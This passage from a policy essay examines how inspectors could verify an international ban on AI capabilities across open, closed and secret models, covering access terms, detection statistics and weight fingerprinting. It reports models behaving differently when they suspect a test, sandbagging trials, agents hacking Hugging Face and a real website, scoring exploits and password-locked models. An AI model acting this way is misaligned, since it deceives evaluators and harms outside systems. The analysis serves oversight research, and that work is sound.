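Even if governments agreed on a threshold, a test and a modification budget, their inspectors would still need access to the model. A breach is therefore easiest to prove against an open model, which inspectors can download. For any other model, they depend on the developer granting access, a public interface, or spies and informers. Proving a breach against a closed model need not be much harder if its developer cooperates fully, but it is far harder against a model that a state keeps secret.

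### Four kinds of access

| Kind of model | What testers can do | Who can stop them | Whether other laboratories can repeat the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | Remove refusals, fine-tune, read and change activations | No one | Yes, on identical weights |
| Closed, developer cooperates | Test versions without refusals or filters, but seldom fine-tune | The developer | Only if the developer admits them too |
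| Closed, interface only | Send prompts, with filters and usage limits in place | The provider | Partly, until the provider changes or withdraws the model |
| Secret state programme | Nothing, unless spies or insiders supply evidence | The state | No |

Some of those free to test an open model lack the means to do so. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss needed equipment and skills that are uncommon outside the major AI laboratories. The company therefore asked outside assessors to review its methods and results rather than repeat the work themselves. The review took several weeks and led OpenAI to change its procedure. A small country could download a model with trillions of parameters and still be unable to run a serious worst-case test on it.

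Testers who have only a public interface are much worse off. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that filters can hide how capable a model is, and that usage limits can leave testers too few answers for reliable statistics. The provider can also close their accounts. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that OpenAI switched off its system for banning users when UK AISI attacked its safeguards against biological misuse in 2025. By the end of the project, developing a successful attack set off so many alarms that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user who tried it.

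Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed any speculation about being tested from the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. The model's rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13% to 24%. Ordinary interfaces do not allow such edits.

That result concerns how a model chooses to act, and recognising a test does not always lower a capability score. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 showed clear signs of suspecting a test in 52% of Apollo's trials for sandbagging, yet still answered correctly. Testers with only an interface cannot tell whether the model they are testing scores lower when it suspects a test. A successful test still proves the capability, as when Kimi K3 completed an attack before its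 weights were public, but a failed one is even weaker evidence than usual that the model lacks it.

### What cooperating developers have provided

Anthropic and OpenAI described their arrangements with the American and British institutes in September 2025. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that Anthropic gave both institutes model versions ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded. Some were "helpful-only" models, which answer any request, even a harmful one. Anthropic also shared its filters' scores, the design of its safeguards and a record of known weaknesses. OpenAI gave UK AISI helpful-only models too, and switched off individual safeguards so that testers could examine the others separately. UK AISI said that both companies had provided the in-depth access it needed.

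For a capability ban, the helpful-only model is the most useful of these because it saves testers the work that the Kimi K2.5 researchers did for under $500. However, testers have to trust that it is as capable as the public version. In 2025 the institutes were dealing with companies that wanted help finding faults in their own filters. But a company that feared a ban could supply a model that answers every question poorly, and testers without the weights would struggle to prove that the public version is more capable.

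Developers have been slower to let outsiders fine-tune. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the deepest access OpenAI had given any outside tester before a release was to a model without filters or training against harmful answers. The longest continuous access lasted between two and three weeks. Charnock and colleagues report that outsiders had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. In three weeks or less, testers can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they usually can't design new tests or rerun the ones that failed.

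The technology for fine-tuning a closed model already exists. Customers of Microsoft's Azure service, for example, can fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-4o without holding its weights. The training runs on the provider's machines, so the provider can read the customer's data and reject it. An inspectorate could use a similar service if the law required the provider to accept hazardous data.

A few outsiders have also had deeper access to the companies. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited reasoning. That summer, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating an incident in which the company's agents had hacked Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*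 (2026), OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the researchers back twice after they raised questions about the data, and gave them more than a thousand complete records of the agents' actions. The researchers were studying the agents' conduct rather than the limits of a model's ability, but a similar visit could also include worst-case fine-tuning.

The conditions on such access would be a serious problem under a ban. OpenAI's standard terms, published in November 2025, require testers to get written approval before publishing and class the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. Under these terms, a tester that found a banned capability in an unreleased model could not announce it without permission from the company it was accusing.

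METR negotiated better terms for its study of the four companies. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), no company had a right to approve the final text, but each could redact its own non-public information and could withdraw silently before approving any disclosures. METR also says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its conclusions, partly because it needs good relations with the companies. That is reasonable for an organisation that depends on invitations, but an inspector would need a right of entry.

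Britain's experience in 2026 shows how quickly access by invitation can end. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that in April UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement. On 8 July a minister told Parliament that the institute was receiving early access to the main models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

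UK AISI has no power to make companies let it test their models. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners on 1 September, and IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* said that American organisations had tested it beforehand but UK AISI had not. By 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) was citing reports that the institute would not get new models from either company. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quoted the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex as saying that an institute relying on companies to volunteer "has no teeth". Microsoft, Google and xAI have agreed to let the American and British governments' institutes test their models, according to IT Pro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*.

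### A worked example of detection

In this invented example, there are twenty open models and twenty secret ones, and half of each group break a ban. Inspectors test every open model and detect 90% of the breaches. They test only 10% of the secret models and detect 70% of the breaches among those, because they have less access and less time. In both groups, inspectors wrongly find a breach in 10% of the compliant models they test.

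Inspectors expect to find 10 × 0.9 = 9 breaches among the ten guilty open models and 10 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.7 among the ten guilty secret ones. They also expect 10 × 0.1 = 1 false finding for open models and 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 for secret ones.

| | Open models | Secret models |
|---|---|---|
| Models that break the ban | 10 | 10 |
| Breaches correctly found | 9 | 0.7 |
| Innocent models wrongly condemned | 1 | 0.1 |
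| All findings | 10 | 0.8 |
| Chance that a finding is correct | 90% | 87.5% |
| Chance that a model with no finding against it is guilty | 10% | 48% |

About 93% of the findings are against open models, although both groups break the ban equally often. Anyone who judged by the number of findings would conclude that open developers are the main offenders. They could reach the same conclusion even if open developers broke the ban less often. If 5 of the 20 open models and 15 of the 20 closed ones broke the ban, inspectors would expect 6 findings against open models and 1.1 against closed ones.

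A finding that a secret model has the banned capability is almost as reliable as the same finding about an open model, but the absence of a finding is less informative for a secret model. An open model with no finding against it probably lacks the capability, because inspectors have tested it. If there is no finding against a secret model, the chance that it has the capability is still 48%, barely below the 50% assumed before inspections began.

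Most of the gap comes from models that inspectors never examine. Raising their test's detection rate on secret models from 70% to 90% would increase the expected number of breaches found from 0.7 to 0.9, while examining every secret model with the 70% test would increase it to 7.

A government could correct for both effects if it knew enough. Let *f* be the share of examined models with findings against them, *d* the share of breaches that the test catches, and *a* the false-alarm rate. The share of models that really break the ban is then

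*p* = (*f* − *a*) / (*d* − *a*).

For open models, *f* is 10 out of 20, so *p* = (0.5 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 50%. For secret models, *f* is 0.8 out of the two that inspectors expect to examine, so *p* = (0.4 − 0.1) / (0.7 − 0.1), which is also 50%. The correction works only if inspectors choose models at random and know how accurate their tests are. Spies can examine only the models they manage to obtain, two models are far too few for an estimate, and no one can measure how often tests miss capabilities in models that nobody fully understands. A treaty organisation should at least publish how many models it examined alongside how many it found in breach.

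### Whether open models are uniquely exposed

Open developers would have good reason to complain about a capability ban, because anyone, including a rival company, a hostile government or a student, can test their models without permission and keep testing them indefinitely. A better fine-tuning method invented in 2030 could be used on every open model from 2026, whereas the closed models from that year will probably have been retired and their developers may have deleted them. Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders need lasting access to superseded models to repeat earlier tests. A treaty could reduce this difference by making developers deposit a sealed copy of each closed model's weights.

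More testers also produce more false alarms. If ten laboratories test a model that lacks the banned capability, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly reporting that capability, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If a single positive result were enough to prove a breach, popular open models would be much more likely to be wrongly found in breach than closed models that only one laboratory had tested.

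Requiring several laboratories to confirm a finding reduces errors, and this is far easier with open weights. If three laboratories test a model and at least two must agree, the false-alarm rate falls from 10% for a single laboratory to 2.8%, and the detection rate rises from 90% to 97.2%. These figures assume independent errors. Laboratories that fine-tune a model on the same flawed examples could all make the same mistake, so at least one should prepare its own. An accused developer can also repeat the test and publish the results. In the auditing game, Baobab's honest developer would have been far better off with public weights than with a single confident report against it.

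The complaint is weaker when the closed model's developer cooperates or is compelled to. A helpful-only version, a fine-tuning service that accepts hazardous data, and access to activations would together give inspectors most of what they get from downloading an open model. They might learn more, because the developer can also provide training data, internal test results, and engineers who know the model. Charnock and colleagues include this kind of full disclosure in the deepest level of access.

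A government can compel access to closed models within its own borders, but abroad it needs a treaty that penalizes refusal. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, observe that inspectors can presume a violation when a party will not cooperate, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. Under that rule, a closed-model developer that turned inspectors away would be presumed in breach without any test. This is a much better answer to the complaint that breaches are easier to prove against open models than weakening the tests of those models.

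A banned capability that is easy to test for in an open model can still be hard to stop. If inspectors find a breach after the model's release, the developer may pay a fine, but the capability stays in circulation, whereas the developer of a closed model can withdraw it the same day. Developers who choose open release should therefore expect to submit the weights before release, when a finding is most useful. At that point they are in the same position as closed developers.

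Public testing is itself dangerous, because every worst-case test creates another hazardous copy. Even ordinary tests can go wrong. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that Irregular had accidentally left a test environment connected to the internet. The model under test broke into a real website that happened to have the same name as its fictional target. If a ban encouraged dozens of laboratories to fine-tune open models for hacking, some would be less careful than Irregular. Governments might reasonably license the laboratories that run the most dangerous tests, and anyone could still check the safer tests.

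### Rival states as judges

A government that tests a rival country's models has an interest in the result. It may want to discredit a competitor, or to protect its own companies by never testing their models. The American institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is becoming harder for others to regard as neutral. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its staff were informally answering to a White House office, although it is meant to be an independent division of the Commerce Department.

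The rules of American testing are not public either. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but had not released it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later declined to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them. China would have little reason to accept a verdict on DeepSeek from an institute that tested models under unpublished rules, and the United States would be unlikely to accept a Chinese ministry's verdict on Amazon's Ergo.

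Open weights make a breach easier to prove, because the accused country can check the result in its own laboratories. In the disagreement over DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, both sides could run the model. But a government can't safely publish the material it used to bring out a capability for making pathogens, so only the few laboratories trusted with that material could repeat the most important tests. Repeating tests also doesn't stop a government from choosing its targets selectively and producing a stream of accurate findings against its rival's open models while its own closed models go untested.

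A treaty could deal with selective testing by fixing in advance which models are tested, for instance every model above a certain size or amount of training computation. Each country could nominate a laboratory, a third laboratory could come from a neutral country, and a finding would need the agreement of two of the three. The body that runs the tests should not also set the punishment. Baker and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks compliance and refers apparent breaches to states, mainly through the UN Security Council.

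Many results will fall close to the threshold, so the proposed responses to unclear evidence escalate in steps. Inspectors can ask for an explanation, then open a focused investigation, then demand more intrusive checks. If doubts remain, they can call for a temporary halt to the computers involved or impose a partial penalty. Most of these steps would work for a closed model, but halting the developer's computers would achieve almost nothing for an open model that is already public.

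### How equal testing might work

Equal testing would mean putting open and closed models through the same tests with the same modification budget, and being equally sure that inspectors had the right weights. The main tools are secure hardware and digital fingerprints. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string computed from a model's weights, and changing even one weight produces a different string. A test could proceed as follows:

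1. The developer registers the model's fingerprint before releasing the model or putting it into service.
2. Inspectors load the weights into hardware that runs only code both sides have approved, and that keeps each side's secrets from the other. The chip computes the fingerprint and signs it with a secret key, which proves that these are the registered weights.
3. Inspectors remove refusals, fine-tune within the budget and run the tests. Only the agreed results leave the machine.
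4. When a closed model goes into service, the chips that run it report its fingerprint again. For an open release, anyone can compute the fingerprint of the download.

Scher and Thiergart consider this approach mostly solved in principle for basic tests. In 2024, however, the relevant security feature on Nvidia's H100 chips worked on only one chip at a time, and its designers had not built it to resist advanced physical attacks. A model the size of Kimi K3 needs many chips, and an inspected state would have physical control of its own chips. Scher and Thiergart estimated that this method of proving a model's identity would take one to four years to develop, and were unsure whether existing chips could ever be secure enough.

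Fine-tuning is hard to do in a system that runs only approved code, because testers change their methods as results come in. Scher and Thiergart suggest a less technical alternative, in which inspectors use a data centre that both sides trust. They also raise the possibility that the two countries could jointly build an AI system to do the fine-tuning and report only the outcome. That system would itself need testing, by people who have good reason to distrust each other.

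Developers and testers of a closed model both have secrets to protect. *Position* (2025), a paper on testing proprietary AI, calls this the problem of mutual privacy and argues that current methods do especially little to protect the testers. Testers need to keep their questions from the developer, but a developer cannot safely run questions it can't see. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, give the example of an inspector who slips in a test of whether a model recognises a certain camouflage pattern, and so learns about a weakness in the other country's army. They suggest having neutral states check the questions, or making each side commit to its questions before it learns how the other will check them, but they do not regard the problem as solved. The problem hardly arises with open weights, because an inspector can ask a public model anything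 in private.

A fingerprint can show that two sets of weights are identical, but developers update closed models often, so the match may not last. Scher and Thiergart propose secure records of each change, so that a developer could prove that its current model differs only slightly from the one inspectors tested. But a small change to the weights can cause a large change in ability. In Che and colleagues' experiments, a single step of fine-tuning undid much of the effect of most unlearning methods.

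The modification budget offers a better way to handle updates. Suppose a developer turns a tested model *M* into *M*′ at a cost of *u*. Whatever somebody can make from *M*′ with a budget of *B*, they can also make from *M* for at most *B* + *u*, as long as the costs simply add up. Therefore

*C*(*M*′, *B*) ≤ *C*(*M*, *B* + *u*).

Inspectors could test the original model with a slightly larger budget and then allow small updates without a new test. They would have to total what the developer spends on successive updates, because many small updates could add up to a large change. Even then, the larger testing budget would make a hidden breach less likely but would not rule it out.

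A shared budget has to cover the test conditions as well as the fine-tuning. OpenAI's 2026 playbook cites a UK AISI experiment in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on simulated network attacks by up to 59%, and scores were still rising at the highest limit. If inspectors allowed a closed model 10 million tokens and an open one 100 million because it was cheaper to run, they could find only the open model in breach even if the two were equally capable. The tests must also exclude successes that come from exploiting flaws in the scoring. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours once reviewers disqualified the tasks on which the model had done this.

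Closed developers may object to an equal budget, because the public cannot fine-tune weights it does not have. The objection is sound if the ban targets misuse by the public. A model on well-guarded servers is less dangerous than the same model offered for download, and a rule on release could fairly treat them differently. But the objection fails if the ban is on the capability itself, because the developer can modify its own model, a government can order it to, and thieves may take the weights. Drafters who want to credit closed models for their security should write a rule about release and test the security, instead of presenting a test with a smaller budget as a neutral measure of ability.

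Governments can act on some of this before the hardware is ready. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends that developers, testers and policymakers adopt the same security standards and definitions of access. Common definitions would help because "access" can currently mean anything from a week with a chat interface to permission to retrain the model.

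Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. Verification would show which model a data centre runs, but it would not fix weaknesses in the tests of that model. They warn that a password-locked model might still pass every known test. They also note that a developer could link several smaller models into a system more powerful than any of them, so a compliant model might be part of a system that breaks the rules.

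### Models that nobody has declared

All of these procedures start with a model that inspectors know about. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four claims: declared models are what their owners say they are, those models pass the tests, known data centres do no undeclared work, and there are no hidden data centres. A state that wants to cheat will do so on whichever claim is hardest to check, so the weakest check roughly determines the strength of the whole system. If inspectors catch 90% of breaches among declared models and 7% among secret ones, a determined cheater will use a secret model and face about a 7% risk of being caught.

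Undeclared work in a known data centre is easier to check for than a hidden data centre. Harack and colleagues describe hardware that could record every model loaded into a chip's memory, so that an owner could prove it had run only registered models. To rule out hidden data centres, the usual proposal is to track AI chips from the factory onwards. Baker and colleagues set out six layers of checks on large-scale computing. Three use security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

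They expect that states could get around the equipment until researchers make much more progress on it. The methods that rely on people are available sooner, but their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A small, well-paid team in a military laboratory might keep the secret for years.

Intelligence agencies have a better chance of detecting a breach when a state uses its model widely. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a large effect on the economy could reveal a powerful system, but expect that its use for AI research or cyberattacks could be hard to detect. This is a problem for the red line on cyberattacks, since a state would have good reason to use that capability in secret.

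An agency might even steal the weights and test them, as Scher and Thiergart mention. This would give it full white-box access, but it would still struggle to prove anything in public. The accused state could deny that the weights were its own, and the agency could not show where it got them without exposing its source. At best, such evidence might persuade allies or justify a demand for inspection.

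Undeclared models can also come from open ones. Anyone can download a model that complies with the ban and privately fine-tune it until it no longer complies. Baker and colleagues limit their methods to projects that use thousands of chips for months, whereas the Kimi K2.5 researchers needed about ten hours. Inspectors have little hope of finding every altered copy, but they can estimate what the copies can do by running a worst-case test on the original. As far as the testers' skill allows, this test covers every copy that somebody could make within its budget. If a state trains a model in secret, inspectors have no public original to test.
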